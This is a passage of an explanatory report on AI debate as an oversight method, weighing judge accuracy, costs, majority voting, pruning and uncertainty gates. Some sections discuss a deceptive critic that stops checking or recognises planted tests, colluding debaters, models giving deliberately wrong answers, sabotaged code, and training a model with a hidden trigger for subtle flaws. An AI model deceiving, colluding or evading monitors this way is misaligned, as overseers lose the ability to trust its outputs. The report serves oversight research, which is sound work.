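| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Of the 92 people, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one and four switched the other way. Consultancy did not help people. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Among the models, debate clearly helped GPT-5.2 but clearly harmed Gemma, a small open model.

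The title overstates the contrast. The people improved most, but they ended up right only 57.6% of the time. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so their final accuracy may have been no better than chance. All the larger models had much higher final accuracy, which matters more than improvement for a verdict on a live query.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, because the models probably knew many of the answers from their training data. A developer has little need for a debate about something the judge already knows. To make the models start from ignorance or error, Carro and colleagues also instructed them to hold true or false beliefs about each topic. Accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but barely changed for the other three large models. These results are hard to interpret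 because the instructions told each model both to keep its assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues partly explains this. It found that debate helped model judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Without this advantage, debate did little better than asking the judge directly, and it could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. In a deployed chatbot, the judge would normally see the same prompt as the debaters, so they would not have this advantage. Debate may be more useful for an agent with a very long history, because the debaters can point the judge to the passages that matter when it cannot read or follow all of it.

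Elasky and colleagues found that a judge can be too weak or too strong to benefit from debate on code and logic problems. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum summary of their results, debate improved verdicts when Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and when a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model judged one with 122 billion. It failed when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the 35-billion one, and when gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B. Some of the judges that failed summarised the critic's reasoning without engaging with it. Others could already tell right solutions from wrong ones as well as the critic could.

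A useful judge therefore has to be strong enough to follow the criticism but weaker than the critic at finding the fault. A developer can test whether a pair of models meets this condition, but would have to repeat the test after replacing either one. In the same experiments, one solution, one criticism and a verdict worked as well as a debate with rebuttals, and this short format costs only about twice as much as a direct answer.

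Changing the format may help a weak judge more than lengthening the debate does. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. Compared with debate, it raised accuracy by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for the stronger ones. This may be because a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed line of reasoning than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. But rewarding agreement removes the protection against collusion that a zero-sum game provides.

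### What a cheap verdict is worth

The judge is a poor place to save money. In the worked example, switching to a much cheaper judge model would cut the bill by only about a tenth, but it could make the verdict less reliable, and the rest of the bill is spent to get that verdict.

Suppose a service produces 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong, and withholds any answer the judge rejects. Suppose also that the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. A judge that is 90% accurate rejects 45 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones. Of the 860 answers that reach users, five are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to 0.6%. A judge that is 60% accurate, slightly better than the people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, rejects 30 wrong answers and 380 right ones. The error rate among the remaining answers is still 3.4%, and the service has withheld 40% of its right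 answers.

Asking several cheap judges does not reliably fix this. Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement from enlarging panels from three models to seven. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and when the researchers made such a panel reach a consensus, accuracy dropped from 49.0% to 44.0%. But letting seven judges drawn from different models discuss the debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the worked example, seven separate verdicts would bring the cost multiple to about 18, not counting any discussion among the judges.

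People benefited more from voting. Groups of three, which the researchers assembled afterwards from people who had read the same debate, were right 62.5% of the time by majority vote and 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Three people at 11 minutes each would cost $8.80 per query. Confidence was also useful for single judges. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident, so a service that accepted only those would need another way to handle the rest.

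These figures may also overstate how well the judges perform, because the debaters weren't trained against them. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, critics learned more easily to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots than to convince it of the true solution. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes a simpler weakness in an earlier AI judge, which believed a single consultant about 90% of the time, whatever the consultant argued. An opponent should make this weakness harder to exploit, provided the judge can follow what the opponent says.

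### Trusting an answer unless the other model objects

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes using human judges in training but not in deployment. The original debate theorem allowed debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might need an impossible amount of work to defend a true answer. In a doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of work, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, and the judge does even less work.

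One of their theorems concerns a computation that takes *T* steps and uses an amount *S* of memory. The debaters need time proportional to *T* log *T*, only a little more than the computation itself, and the judge needs time proportional to *S* log *T*. The judge has to ask a person only a constant number of questions, however long the computation is. Their example is a long legal contract, for which a human rater would check a small, fixed number of sentences instead of reading the whole document.

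These results apply only if the models can write out their reasoning in steps that a careful person could have checked. Much expert judgement may not come in that form.

During training, models A and B play this game against each other, and people answer the judge's questions. In deployment, A still answers and B still checks, but nobody consults a person. The system accepts A's output unless B stops the debate or points out a flaw.

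Having B object to the answer is cheap. At the lengths and prices in the worked example, B reads the prompt and the answer and writes a 200-token objection, which brings the total to about 1.6 times the cost of the direct answer and adds about three and a half seconds. The total would rise to about 2.3 times if B first reasoned for 1,000 tokens, and further if A had to write out its reasoning in full for B to check.

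The saving comes from relying on B for everything the judge used to do. B has to be able to find the flaws in A's output and keep looking for them when no verdict follows. In training, B is rewarded for a successful objection and penalized for a bad one. Neither happens in deployment, so its effort depends on behaviour learned in training carrying over to new queries. B must also correctly predict what a person would consider a flaw. In the theory, both models can consult human judgement, but in practice they rely on their own learned predictions of it. If A and B are copies of one model, they may make the same wrong prediction, and B will miss A's mistake.

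B's silence is therefore hard to interpret. It could mean that the answer is sound, that B missed a flaw, that B has stopped checking or that the two models are cooperating. A developer can partly tell these apart by inserting answers with known flaws and measuring how often B objects. That would expose a B that had stopped checking altogether, but planted errors may be easier to find than A's own, and a deceptive B might recognise the test.

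B may also object to a correct step. In training, B gains nothing by doing this, because the judge checks the step and rules against B. Without a judge to overrule it, a false objection blocks a good answer. The rule covers when to trust an answer, but not what the service should do with one that B has rejected.

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that B objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. B would flag 40 wrong answers and miss the other 10. It would also flag about 48 right answers, so more than half of its objections would be false alarms.

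The service could refuse to answer those 88 or so queries, which would be safe but annoy users. It could also ask A to try again, which costs little but gives a bad answer more chances to pass. If A keeps giving a wrong answer to the same question, and B has an independent 80% chance of catching it each time, B has a 67% chance of missing it at least once in five attempts.

The service could also send the flagged answers to a person. Each review would cost $2.93, so reviewing fewer than 9% of the answers would add about $0.26 to the average cost of a query, nine times the cost of the direct answer. If the reviewer could check only the step that B objected to, and this took two minutes instead of 11, the added cost would be under five cents. The small reading load in the theory of Debate Query Complexity would help most here, but only if B has pointed to the right step and a person can understand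 it without reading the rest.

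## What debate buys compared with one model given the same compute

The six-turn debate in the worked example costs $0.28, ten times as much as a direct answer. For the same money, a developer could have the original model answer ten separate times and return the most common answer (a majority vote), or have it answer once after about 12,600 tokens of hidden reasoning. Both methods often raise accuracy and neither needs a judge, so a debate has to do more than beat the direct answer to justify its cost.

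Researchers give debate and the methods they compare it with the same budget, but they don't all measure that budget the same way. If both get the same number of model calls, debate costs more because its later calls include earlier messages as input. If both get the same number of generated tokens, that input isn't counted. Comparing costs in money would be most useful to a developer, but few studies do this. Most of these experiments test debate among peers.

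### One agent against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five kinds of team. The two Stanford researchers took questions that require linking several facts from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every system had the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before its final answer. The single agent could use the whole allowance, while each team had to divide it among its members:

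- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into ordered steps, and each agent does one step and passes on its result.
- **Subtasks:** a planner splits the question into independent parts, which agents solve at the same time.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the whole question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer, each criticises the other's answer and writes an improved one, and a judge picks between them.
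- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks the best answer.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two benchmarks.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Roles | Sequential | Subtasks | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.3% |
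| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 39.8% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With a cap of 100 tokens, the models produced almost no useful reasoning under any design. At every larger cap, the single agent had the highest average. Tran and Kiela rate debate as the most consistently strong of the team designs. At the highest caps, it came within a point of the single agent.

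Debate caught up partly by using more tokens, because systems under the same cap can use different amounts. With a cap of 10,000 thinking tokens on FRAMES, Qwen3 used 1,307 when working alone and answered 26.3% of the questions correctly. In a debate it used 4,061 and answered 24.0% correctly. The cap also excludes the tokens the agents read. Debate would probably have done worse in a comparison at equal cost.

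Debate did clearly beat the standard single agent in one important case. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model and MuSiQue the harder benchmark, and there debate scored 47.0% against 41.9% at a cap of 5,000. It also used about three times as many thinking tokens, by Gemini's own count. Tran and Kiela then told a single agent to list the question's ambiguities and weigh at least two interpretations before answering. It reached 45.5% with about half the thinking tokens of the debate. A few lines of instruction therefore gave most of the improvement. (Gemini's counts are a rough guide, because they can be several times the length of the reasoning it displays.)

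To explain why one agent should do at least as well, Tran and Kiela use the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Call the correct answer *Y*, everything the single agent has read and thought *C*, and the messages that team members pass to one another *M*. The team produces *M* from *C*, so *M* cannot contain more information about *Y* than *C* does:

- *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

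Here *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Anyone who could guess *Y* from *M* could do equally well from *C* by working out *M* first. So the lowest achievable error rate from *C* is no higher than from *M*.

The inequality describes an ideal reasoner that makes full use of *C*, however much work that takes. A mathematics question determines its answer, so no message can add information about it, but a message that points out a mistake can still save a model a lot of work. The assumption of an ideal reasoner is even less suitable when debate is used for oversight, where the judge needs the debaters because it cannot make full use of *C* by itself.

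The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reported two exceptions to the single agent's advantage. Teams did better when the text was badly corrupted, and they gained more when built on weaker models. Tran and Kiela's paper supports the claim about corrupted text only narrowly. They damaged the reasoning Qwen3 had already written, then had it answer from the damaged version. The sequential team led 22.5% to 20.0% when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, but the single agent led 24.3% to 21.7% when they replaced 30%. The single agent also stayed ahead when they inserted irrelevant sentences. They did not run debate in this test.

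Tran and Kiela cite earlier research for the claim about weaker models, but their own results don't show it. Across five versions of Gemini with no cap on thinking, the single agent led the sequential team by 0.2 to 3.9 points, and the lead did not grow or shrink steadily as the models improved. Debate's best result came from the strongest of their four main models.

### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

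Majority voting is an even simpler alternative, and it has done well against peer debate. *Think More or Read More?* compares the two across five open models and four reasoning tasks, with the same number of agents and the same limit on the text each agent can read and write. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. The gap was widest when the text limit was tight and nearly disappeared when it was generous. However, the paper cites one study that found the opposite when each agent had its own context.

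The same paper gives a formula for when voting helps. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability β, and that a wrong answer is the most common wrong one with probability *c*. The correct answer's lead over its strongest rival is:

- δ = β − (1 − β)*c*

δ is positive only when β is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If the model's wrong answers are scattered, so that *c* is 0.25, it needs to be right more than 20% of the time for voting to help. If it makes the same mistake every time it is wrong, *c* is 1 and it must be right more than half the time. When δ is negative, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

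Similar agents also make some of the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, then *n* votes are equivalent to *n*/(1 + ρ(*n* − 1)) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, nine votes are equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than five. A developer who has already drawn ten samples may therefore gain little from drawing ten more. Another method could still help if reading a different answer or a criticism lets a model correct mistakes that resampling repeats.

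### Two results in favour of debate

Huang and Caragea compared debate with majority voting in an experiment on product photographs and titles, allowing each method ten calls to GPT-4o. Two copies of the model debated for five rounds, while the vote took the majority answer from ten attempts by a single copy. They report 87.91% accuracy for debate, 86.69% for the majority vote and 85.68% for a single answer.

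Debate's real lead over voting is probably smaller. The 87.91% matches the result of picking the best round separately for each of the five product categories, which a developer could not do without already knowing the answers. The debate has used ten calls only at round five, where the category results average about 87.2%, although the paper prints 86.83%. Those figures put debate's lead over the vote at between two and eight products out of 1,610. Five agents debating for two rounds also use ten calls, and they scored 86.15%, slightly worse than the vote.

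The shortest debate, in which two agents answered and then reconsidered once, scored 87.42% with four calls, compared with 86.69% for a vote over ten samples. Huang and Caragea found this setting by trying several on the same products, so part of the lead may be luck. But the result suggests that one exchange can be more accurate than many samples, with fewer calls, when the evidence comes in two forms and each agent may have overlooked something.

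*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for peer debate at equal cost. Its debates ran for three rounds and used three inexpensive models from different companies (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral Small 3.2). It also adjusts for the models' different prices, which counting tokens would miss.

Their method, conditional progressive pruning, controls which answers each agent reads:

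1. All three models answer the question.
2. Before the next round, a small neural network decides whether each agent should reread its own answer.
3. The network then decides whether the agent should read each of the other answers, taking into account what it has already chosen.
4. The agents answer again, and the process repeats for the last round.

Ye and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, with the largest reward for choices that turned a wrong answer into a right one and the largest penalty for choices that did the reverse. The table gives accuracy, then compute as a share of that used by a full debate in which every debater reads everything.

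| Method | Hard mathematics | Graduate-level science | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote across the three models | 64.00% (cost 108%) | 62.67% (57%) | 66.17% (79%) |
| Full debate | 65.67% (100%) | 67.50% (100%) | 63.67% (100%) |
| Pruned debate | 68.17% (99%) | 68.67% (98%) | 66.33% (99%) |

In mathematics, pruned debate beat voting by four points at a slightly lower cost. In science, the vote shown cost much less than the debate, but a vote among samples from Grok alone cost 91% as much as the debate and still scored only 63.33%. On broad knowledge, the two methods tied, and debate cost 26% more. Each test set had 100 questions, so a four-point lead is a difference of four questions.

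Ye and colleagues gave each model longer chains of reasoning on the mathematics problems, but this did not help, and none scored above 51.00%. This result differs from Tran and Kiela's, perhaps because Ye and colleagues used small models, or because models from three companies have more varied knowledge than several copies of one model.

After Grok 4.1 was withdrawn, Ye and colleagues switched to Grok 4.3 and looked for methods on the accuracy-cost frontier, meaning that no alternative was both cheaper and at least as accurate. They report that theirs was the only debate method on it. With the early rounds cut short, their method scored 63.00% in mathematics at 84% of the cost of a full debate. By their figures, a 12-sample majority vote is also on the frontier, scoring 62.00% at 68% of the cost of a full debate. A developer would therefore pay 23% more for the shortened debate than for the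 vote and get one extra right answer in 100. With the early rounds at full length, the method scores 65.17% at 91.5% of the cost, or about three more right answers in 100 than the vote for a third more money.

### Facts that only one agent has

Debate should be most valuable when the agents know different things, but groups of agents often fail to use information that only one of them has. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test based on psychologists' "hidden profile" experiments with people. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while facts held by individual agents showed that the other was better.

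Groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups built on the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, over 400 trials per model. Guessing would have been right half the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. In these groups, as in human ones, members may never mention what only they know, or may drop it once the others agree.

A developer who can give one model all the evidence should therefore do that before trying a discussion between agents. The result is weaker evidence against judged debate, because Anthropic's agents had no assigned sides, whereas a debater rewarded for defending the better option would have a reason to press the decisive fact. The earlier experiments in which debate helped model judges had this structure, and the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

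With the same compute, agents that share work can also find different things from agents that work separately. In another test, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects, using a shared forum and reviewing one another's findings. Running on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million generated tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's findings were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents had been told to search. Within those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a developer with a larger budget might do better to split it between them than to choose one.

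### Making each debate cheaper

Debate would compare better with voting if it used less compute. One way to save compute is to stop agents from reading messages that contain nothing new. In *S2-MAD* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), software compared the agents' final answers before each exchange. An agent received only answers that differed from its own and from those it had already seen. If there were none, it stayed silent, and the debate ended once all the agents agreed. The table compares this method with other ways of trimming a peer debate. Each row gives savings and accuracy relative to the untrimmed debate in the same study.

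| Change | Saving | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping redundant messages, as tested by Zeng and colleagues | 84–95% of tokens at best, depending on the benchmark | Loss of less than 2 points |
| The same method, rerun by Ye and colleagues | 3–8% of cost | Loss of 2.2–5.7 points |
| Learned pruning (Ye and colleagues) | 0.6–2.4% of cost | Gain of 1.2–2.7 points |
| Learned pruning, trained to remove more messages | 23% of cost | Loss of 2.2 points |
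| Truncating long statements in the first two rounds | 10% of cost | Loss of 1.5 points |
| Truncating more of them | 14% of cost | Loss of 3.3 points |
| Learned pruning with mild truncation | 16% of cost | Gain of 0.8 points |
| Two agents stopping after two rounds instead of five (Huang and Caragea) | 60% of calls | Little change |

The two results for skipping redundant messages differ widely. Most of the saving probably comes from avoiding calls altogether. In the debates run by Ye and colleagues, the three opening answers accounted for about a quarter of the total cost. Stopping as soon as those answers agreed would cut the average cost by 60% if they agreed on 80% of questions, but by 15% if they agreed on 20%. Zeng and colleagues included easy school mathematics and had copies of one model debate each other, both of which make early agreement likely. Ye and colleagues used harder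 questions and three different models. Their small saving suggests that agents seldom agreed at the start, or that their version kept calling agents after they had agreed.

Pruning messages saves little if the number of calls stays the same. In the worked example, about $0.04 of the $0.28 goes to debaters and the judge reading earlier turns, so the debate would still cost 85% as much if nobody read them. In the figures from Ye and colleagues, three rounds in which agents read none of the earlier answers still cost 79 to 85% as much as a full debate. Pruning is better understood as a way to keep misleading messages from agents, which fits its small gains in accuracy.

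A debate can also stop at deadlock, when another round is unlikely to change anyone's answer. Huang and Caragea found that the number of changed answers in GPT-4o's debates fell from 70 in the first exchange to 20 later. By the third round, agents spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. A fixed limit of one exchange would save most of the same compute without software to detect deadlock.

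In the same experiment, debates with fewer agents mostly scored higher. Over two rounds, two copies of GPT-4o scored 87.42%, three scored 86.77%, four 85.22% and five 86.15%. This may not hold for a team of different models. In Ye and colleagues' mathematics test, a vote among the three models' opening answers scored 55.00%, against 48.50% for the best model alone, so each model probably contributed something.

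Truncation saves expensive output tokens, but it cuts off the end of a statement, which may contain the conclusion. Asking the agents for shorter statements might lose less information.

Stopping as soon as the agents agree saves the most compute, but it is the least suitable of the savings for oversight, because two debaters may agree on a false answer. A developer worried about this would have one of them attack the answer even when both had proposed it, and would have to run the calls that early stopping avoids. For oversight, a better way to keep the debate short is to limit it to a single criticism and a verdict.

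### Errors that more samples repeat

The questions in these experiments have known answers, and the models have no incentive to answer them incorrectly. The results measure how often a system reaches the right answer for a given compute budget. When used for oversight, debate is also meant to catch answers that are wrong for reasons that persist across samples.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 70%. A majority vote of nine independent samples will be wrong about 90% of the time. If the model is giving a wrong answer deliberately, all nine samples may contain it, making the vote unanimous. Longer reasoning doesn't solve this either, because a deceptive model can use the extra tokens to mislead more convincingly.

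Copies of a model can behave alike even when their options are almost unlimited. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their software project the same name. Anthropic expects that many agents will likewise make the same bad decision at once.

An opponent can help here because its task is different. A model that reliably makes a certain mistake when answering may still notice it when rewarded for finding faults. The opponent may also miss the mistake, particularly if it is a copy of the model that answered. Debate's value for oversight depends on how often the opponent finds the mistake and whether the judge then believes it. None of the equal-budget comparisons measures either. In Tran and Kiela's debates, for example, the judge's instructions included the two final answers but not the criticisms.

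Accuracy scores also don't count useful rejections. If a judge blocks sabotaged code but nobody produces a working replacement, the system fails the task and scores the same as one that let the code through, even though a developer trying to prevent harm would much rather have the code blocked.

Two experiments come closer to testing oversight. Ye and colleagues ran an adversarial version of their mathematics test, in which the accuracy of majority votes fell to about 20% or lower while that of debates stayed between about 54% and 61%. But much of this recovery didn't require an opponent. When each model reconsidered its own answers before the vote, accuracy rose from about 10% to 47%, which means that many of the errors were not the kind that persists across samples.

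Anthropic tested whether an agent could detect a liar. The agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but the reports overlapped, so honest scouts would eventually contradict it. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Like a debate judge, the agent could not check the facts directly. But it had three honest sources, and a debate judge may have only one, or none if the debaters collude.

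### How to measure the benefit for oversight

An experiment on oversight would need answers with persistent flaws, a judge that cannot easily find them alone, and rivals that cost as much as the debate. It could work as follows:

1. Collect consistent errors by asking a strong model each of many questions ten times and keeping those to which it gives the same wrong answer at least eight times.
2. Create deliberate errors by training a copy of the model to give subtly wrong answers whenever a question has some feature that only the researchers know about.
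3. Mix these with sound answers in realistic proportions.
4. Have a weaker judge estimate the probability that each answer is sound, with the help of one criticism or a full debate. Use a copy of the answering model as the critic in some trials and a different model in others.
5. Spend the same money on alternatives: longer reasoning by the judge alone, several judges voting, more samples from the answering model, and a different model that answers independently so that disagreements can raise an alarm.
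6. Set each method's threshold so that it rejects the same share of sound answers, perhaps 5%, and count how many flawed ones it blocks.

The budget should include everything each participant reads and writes, at its actual price. Researchers should also repeat the comparison at several budgets, because a method that wins when the budget is ten times the cost of a direct answer may lose when it is only twice that cost.

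The benefit per unit of compute would then be the number of extra flawed answers that debate blocks, compared with the best alternative at the same price, divided by the extra money spent. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are flawed. At the prices in the worked example, a short criticism and verdict add about $31 to the cost of 1,000 answers, and a six-turn debate adds about $252. If the criticism blocks 35 flawed answers and its best rival at that price blocks 25, each extra one costs about $3. If the full debate blocks 40 and its best rival blocks 30, each extra one costs about $25. The full debate would be the safer choice and the short criticism the better value. (All these catch rates are invented for illustration.)

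The experiment would need only about 80 flawed answers per method to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 60% fairly reliably, and about 290 to distinguish 80% from 70%. Getting realistic flaws is harder. A model trained to make mistakes may make obvious ones, which would make every method look effective. To avoid this, researchers could train the answering model to get flawed answers past each method in turn, then repeat the comparison at the same levels of compute.

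## Running debates only on selected queries

Many queries don't need a debate, because the direct answer is right or because an error would do little harm. A developer can use a gate to select the queries that do, and pay for debates only on those. The savings depend on how many queries the gate selects and how expensive they are. Debate can then protect only against bad answers to the selected queries, so the gate needs to select most of the bad answers to keep most of the protection.

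### The blended cost

The average cost of a query, as a multiple of the average direct answer, is:

- blended cost = 1 + *f*(*m* − 1) + *g*

Here *m* is the cost of a debate and *g* is the cost of the gate, which runs on every query. Both are measured relative to the cost of a direct answer. The variable *f* is the selected queries' share of the cost of answering all queries directly. The formula uses *m* − 1 because one debater can open with the direct answer, which the model has already written. If the developer discards that answer, the middle term becomes *fm*.

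In *can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, Ozzie Gooen uses the same arithmetic, without the gate, to argue that if the catastrophic risk lies in less than 1% of tasks, a company can apply expensive safety measures only to those tasks. A hundredfold cost on 0.1% of actions, the example mentioned earlier, adds only about 10% to the total (0.001 × 99). This answers the common objection that any company paying for such measures will lose business to a rival that doesn't, which Gooen says assumes the company applies them to everything.

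This is correct if the selected actions cost about as much as the others. But if a share *p* of queries gets a debate, and each of these costs *r* times as much to answer directly as an ordinary query, then *f* = *pr*/(*pr* + 1 − *p*), which can be much larger than *p*. The table does not include the cost of the gate.

| Queries debated | Cost of each relative to the rest | Share of compute (*f*) | Cost multiple (*m*) | Blended cost |
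|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Same | 1% | 10 | 1.09 |
| 1% | 5 times | 4.8% | 10 | 1.43 |
| 1% | 20 times | 16.8% | 10 | 2.51 |
| 0.1% | Same | 0.1% | 100 | 1.10 |
| 0.1% | 20 times | 2.0% | 100 | 2.94 |

The rows with long debated queries are probably more realistic. Moving a company's main database takes far more reading and writing than answering a question about database syntax, and it also needs checking more. When debated queries are 20 times as long as the others, the 10% tax becomes 194%.

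The same thing happens within a single task. In the 50-action agent task described earlier, the history the model reads grows with every action. Debating only the first action would add 3% to the cost, while debating only the last, which might deploy the finished code, would add 30%.

The cost of the gate matters most when debates are rare. In the worked example, a direct answer costs $0.028. If a model at the same price read each prompt and answer to decide whether to hold a debate, the reading alone would cost $0.012, so *g* would be 0.43. The gate would then cost as much as running debates on nearly 5% of queries. A model that costs a tenth as much would lower *g* to about 0.04, and a rule that only checks which tool an agent is about to use would cost almost nothing.

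### Gates that look for uncertainty

Three published methods hold a debate only when the model seems unsure of its first answer. All three are designed to raise accuracy with little compute, and none was tested on a model that was trying to deceive anyone.

The simplest is DOWN, which Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Only When Necessary*, built around a single confidence score:

1. One model answers the question. The software averages the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. If the provider doesn't reveal these, the model rates its own confidence from 0 to 1.
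2. If the score is above a threshold, the answer goes out.
3. If not, two more agents answer. All three then read the other two answers, along with their confidence scores, and revise their own.
4. A majority vote or a judge decides the final answer.

A debate with a vote takes six model calls, while a skipped debate takes one. On 756 reasoning problems based on short narratives, DOWN averaged 1.02 to 1.80 calls, depending on the model. Its accuracy ranged from 0.2 points below full debate to 5.2 points above it. On a second set of 229 questions, DOWN averaged up to 3.16 calls and was less accurate than full debate by 2.6 points with Ministral 8B and 2.2 points with Qwen-2.5 72B. With the Qwen model, it was also slightly less accurate than a single answer.

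The average token probability over a whole response barely changes when a single token has a low probability. If a model gives 199 tokens a probability of 0.95 and the one digit that matters a probability of 0.2, the average falls only from 0.950 to 0.946.

LASE, the method of Yoa and colleagues, avoids this by looking only at the tokens that state the final answer. It takes the lowest probability among them and the highest entropy, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the alternatives. If either suggests uncertainty, the model gets help in stages:

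1. A "devil's advocate" attacks the answer, and the model revises it.
2. If the new answer still looks uncertain, a second agent gives hints without solving the problem, and the model revises again.
3. If that fails too, an agent in the role of an expert explains what the model is missing.

The process stops as soon as an answer passes the check. But checking only the final answer can miss errors, because after a model writes out a page of mistaken working, its confidence in the resulting number may be close to 100%.

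iMAD, from Fan and colleagues, also uses the wording of the response. The model gives an answer with its reasoning, argues against that answer, and then makes a final choice with a confidence score for each side. Software converts this into 41 numbers, including counts of hedging words such as "maybe" and contrasting words such as "however", measures of readability and the confidence scores. A small neural network combines them into a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.7 triggers a debate.

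They trained the network on two question sets that they kept out of the tests, using labels that recorded only whether the first answer was right. They had also tried labelling whether a debate would fix the answer, which is closer to what the gate needs to predict, but this worked badly. Debates fixed only about 6 to 9% of the training cases, and their success depended partly on chance, so nearly identical responses could get opposite labels.

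### What the gates saved and missed

Fan and colleagues compared DOWN and iMAD on the same questions, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, total tokens relative to a single answer.

| Question set | Single answer | Debate on every question | DOWN | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (MEDQA) | 76.6% | 81.9% (6.2) | 79.2% (1.8) | 82.0% (2.0) |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.8% | 89.5% (4.4) | 88.3% (1.2) | 89.2% (1.3) |
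| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.3% | 76.4% (5.6) | 72.6% (1.3) | 84.8% (1.7) |
| Images and outside knowledge (OKVQA) | 88.3% | 89.8% (4.0) | 88.1% (1.2) | 90.3% (1.3) |

DOWN skipped many debates that would have helped. On OKVQA it was no better than a single answer, although debating every question added 1.5 points. One reason is that wrong answers often had high confidence scores, sometimes higher than right ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DOWN because it used a fixed threshold of 0.8, while Eo's team chose a threshold to suit the data. But choosing a threshold this way requires known answers, which a deployed system wouldn't have for its live queries.

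A gate that selects which questions to debate can be more accurate than debating all of them, because debate also makes some right answers wrong. On the medical questions, full debate corrected 11.9% of answers and made 6.6% wrong, a net gain of 5.3 points. iMAD debated only 13.5% of the questions, which corrected 7.1% of all answers and made 1.7% wrong. Its net gain of 5.4 points matched full debate, even though it missed 40% of the answers that debate would have fixed. Across all six question sets, iMAD sent between 47% and 85% of the fixable errors to debate.

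They also report that up to 95.9% of iMAD's decisions were beneficial, but they count skipping a debate as beneficial whenever the debate would not have corrected the answer. A gate that never held a debate would therefore also score highly. On OKVQA, where iMAD scored 95.9%, such a gate would have scored 95.1%. On general knowledge, it would have scored 93.1%, slightly better than iMAD's 92.4%.

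LASE also used far fewer tokens than peer debate. On 500 competition mathematics problems with GPT-4.1-mini, Yoa and colleagues report 74.2% accuracy with 1,800 tokens a question. A single answer scored 73.0% with 1,000 tokens, a seven-sample vote 73.8% with 7,300, and a peer debate 73.8% with 16,100. The gate triggered an exchange on about 23% of the problems. Running the full peer debate on that share would have used about 4,400 tokens a question, averaged over all questions, so most of the saving comes from the gate and the rest from a shorter exchange. Raising the probability threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 increased the share of problems that triggered an exchange from 21% to 43%, but raised accuracy by only one point.

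The blended-cost formula can also help check published results. iMAD debated 13.5% of its medical questions, using 6.2 times the tokens of a single answer. If those questions were of average length, average token use across all the medical questions would be 1.70 times that of a single answer. The reported figure is 1.99, which leaves a plausible 0.29 for the self-critique.

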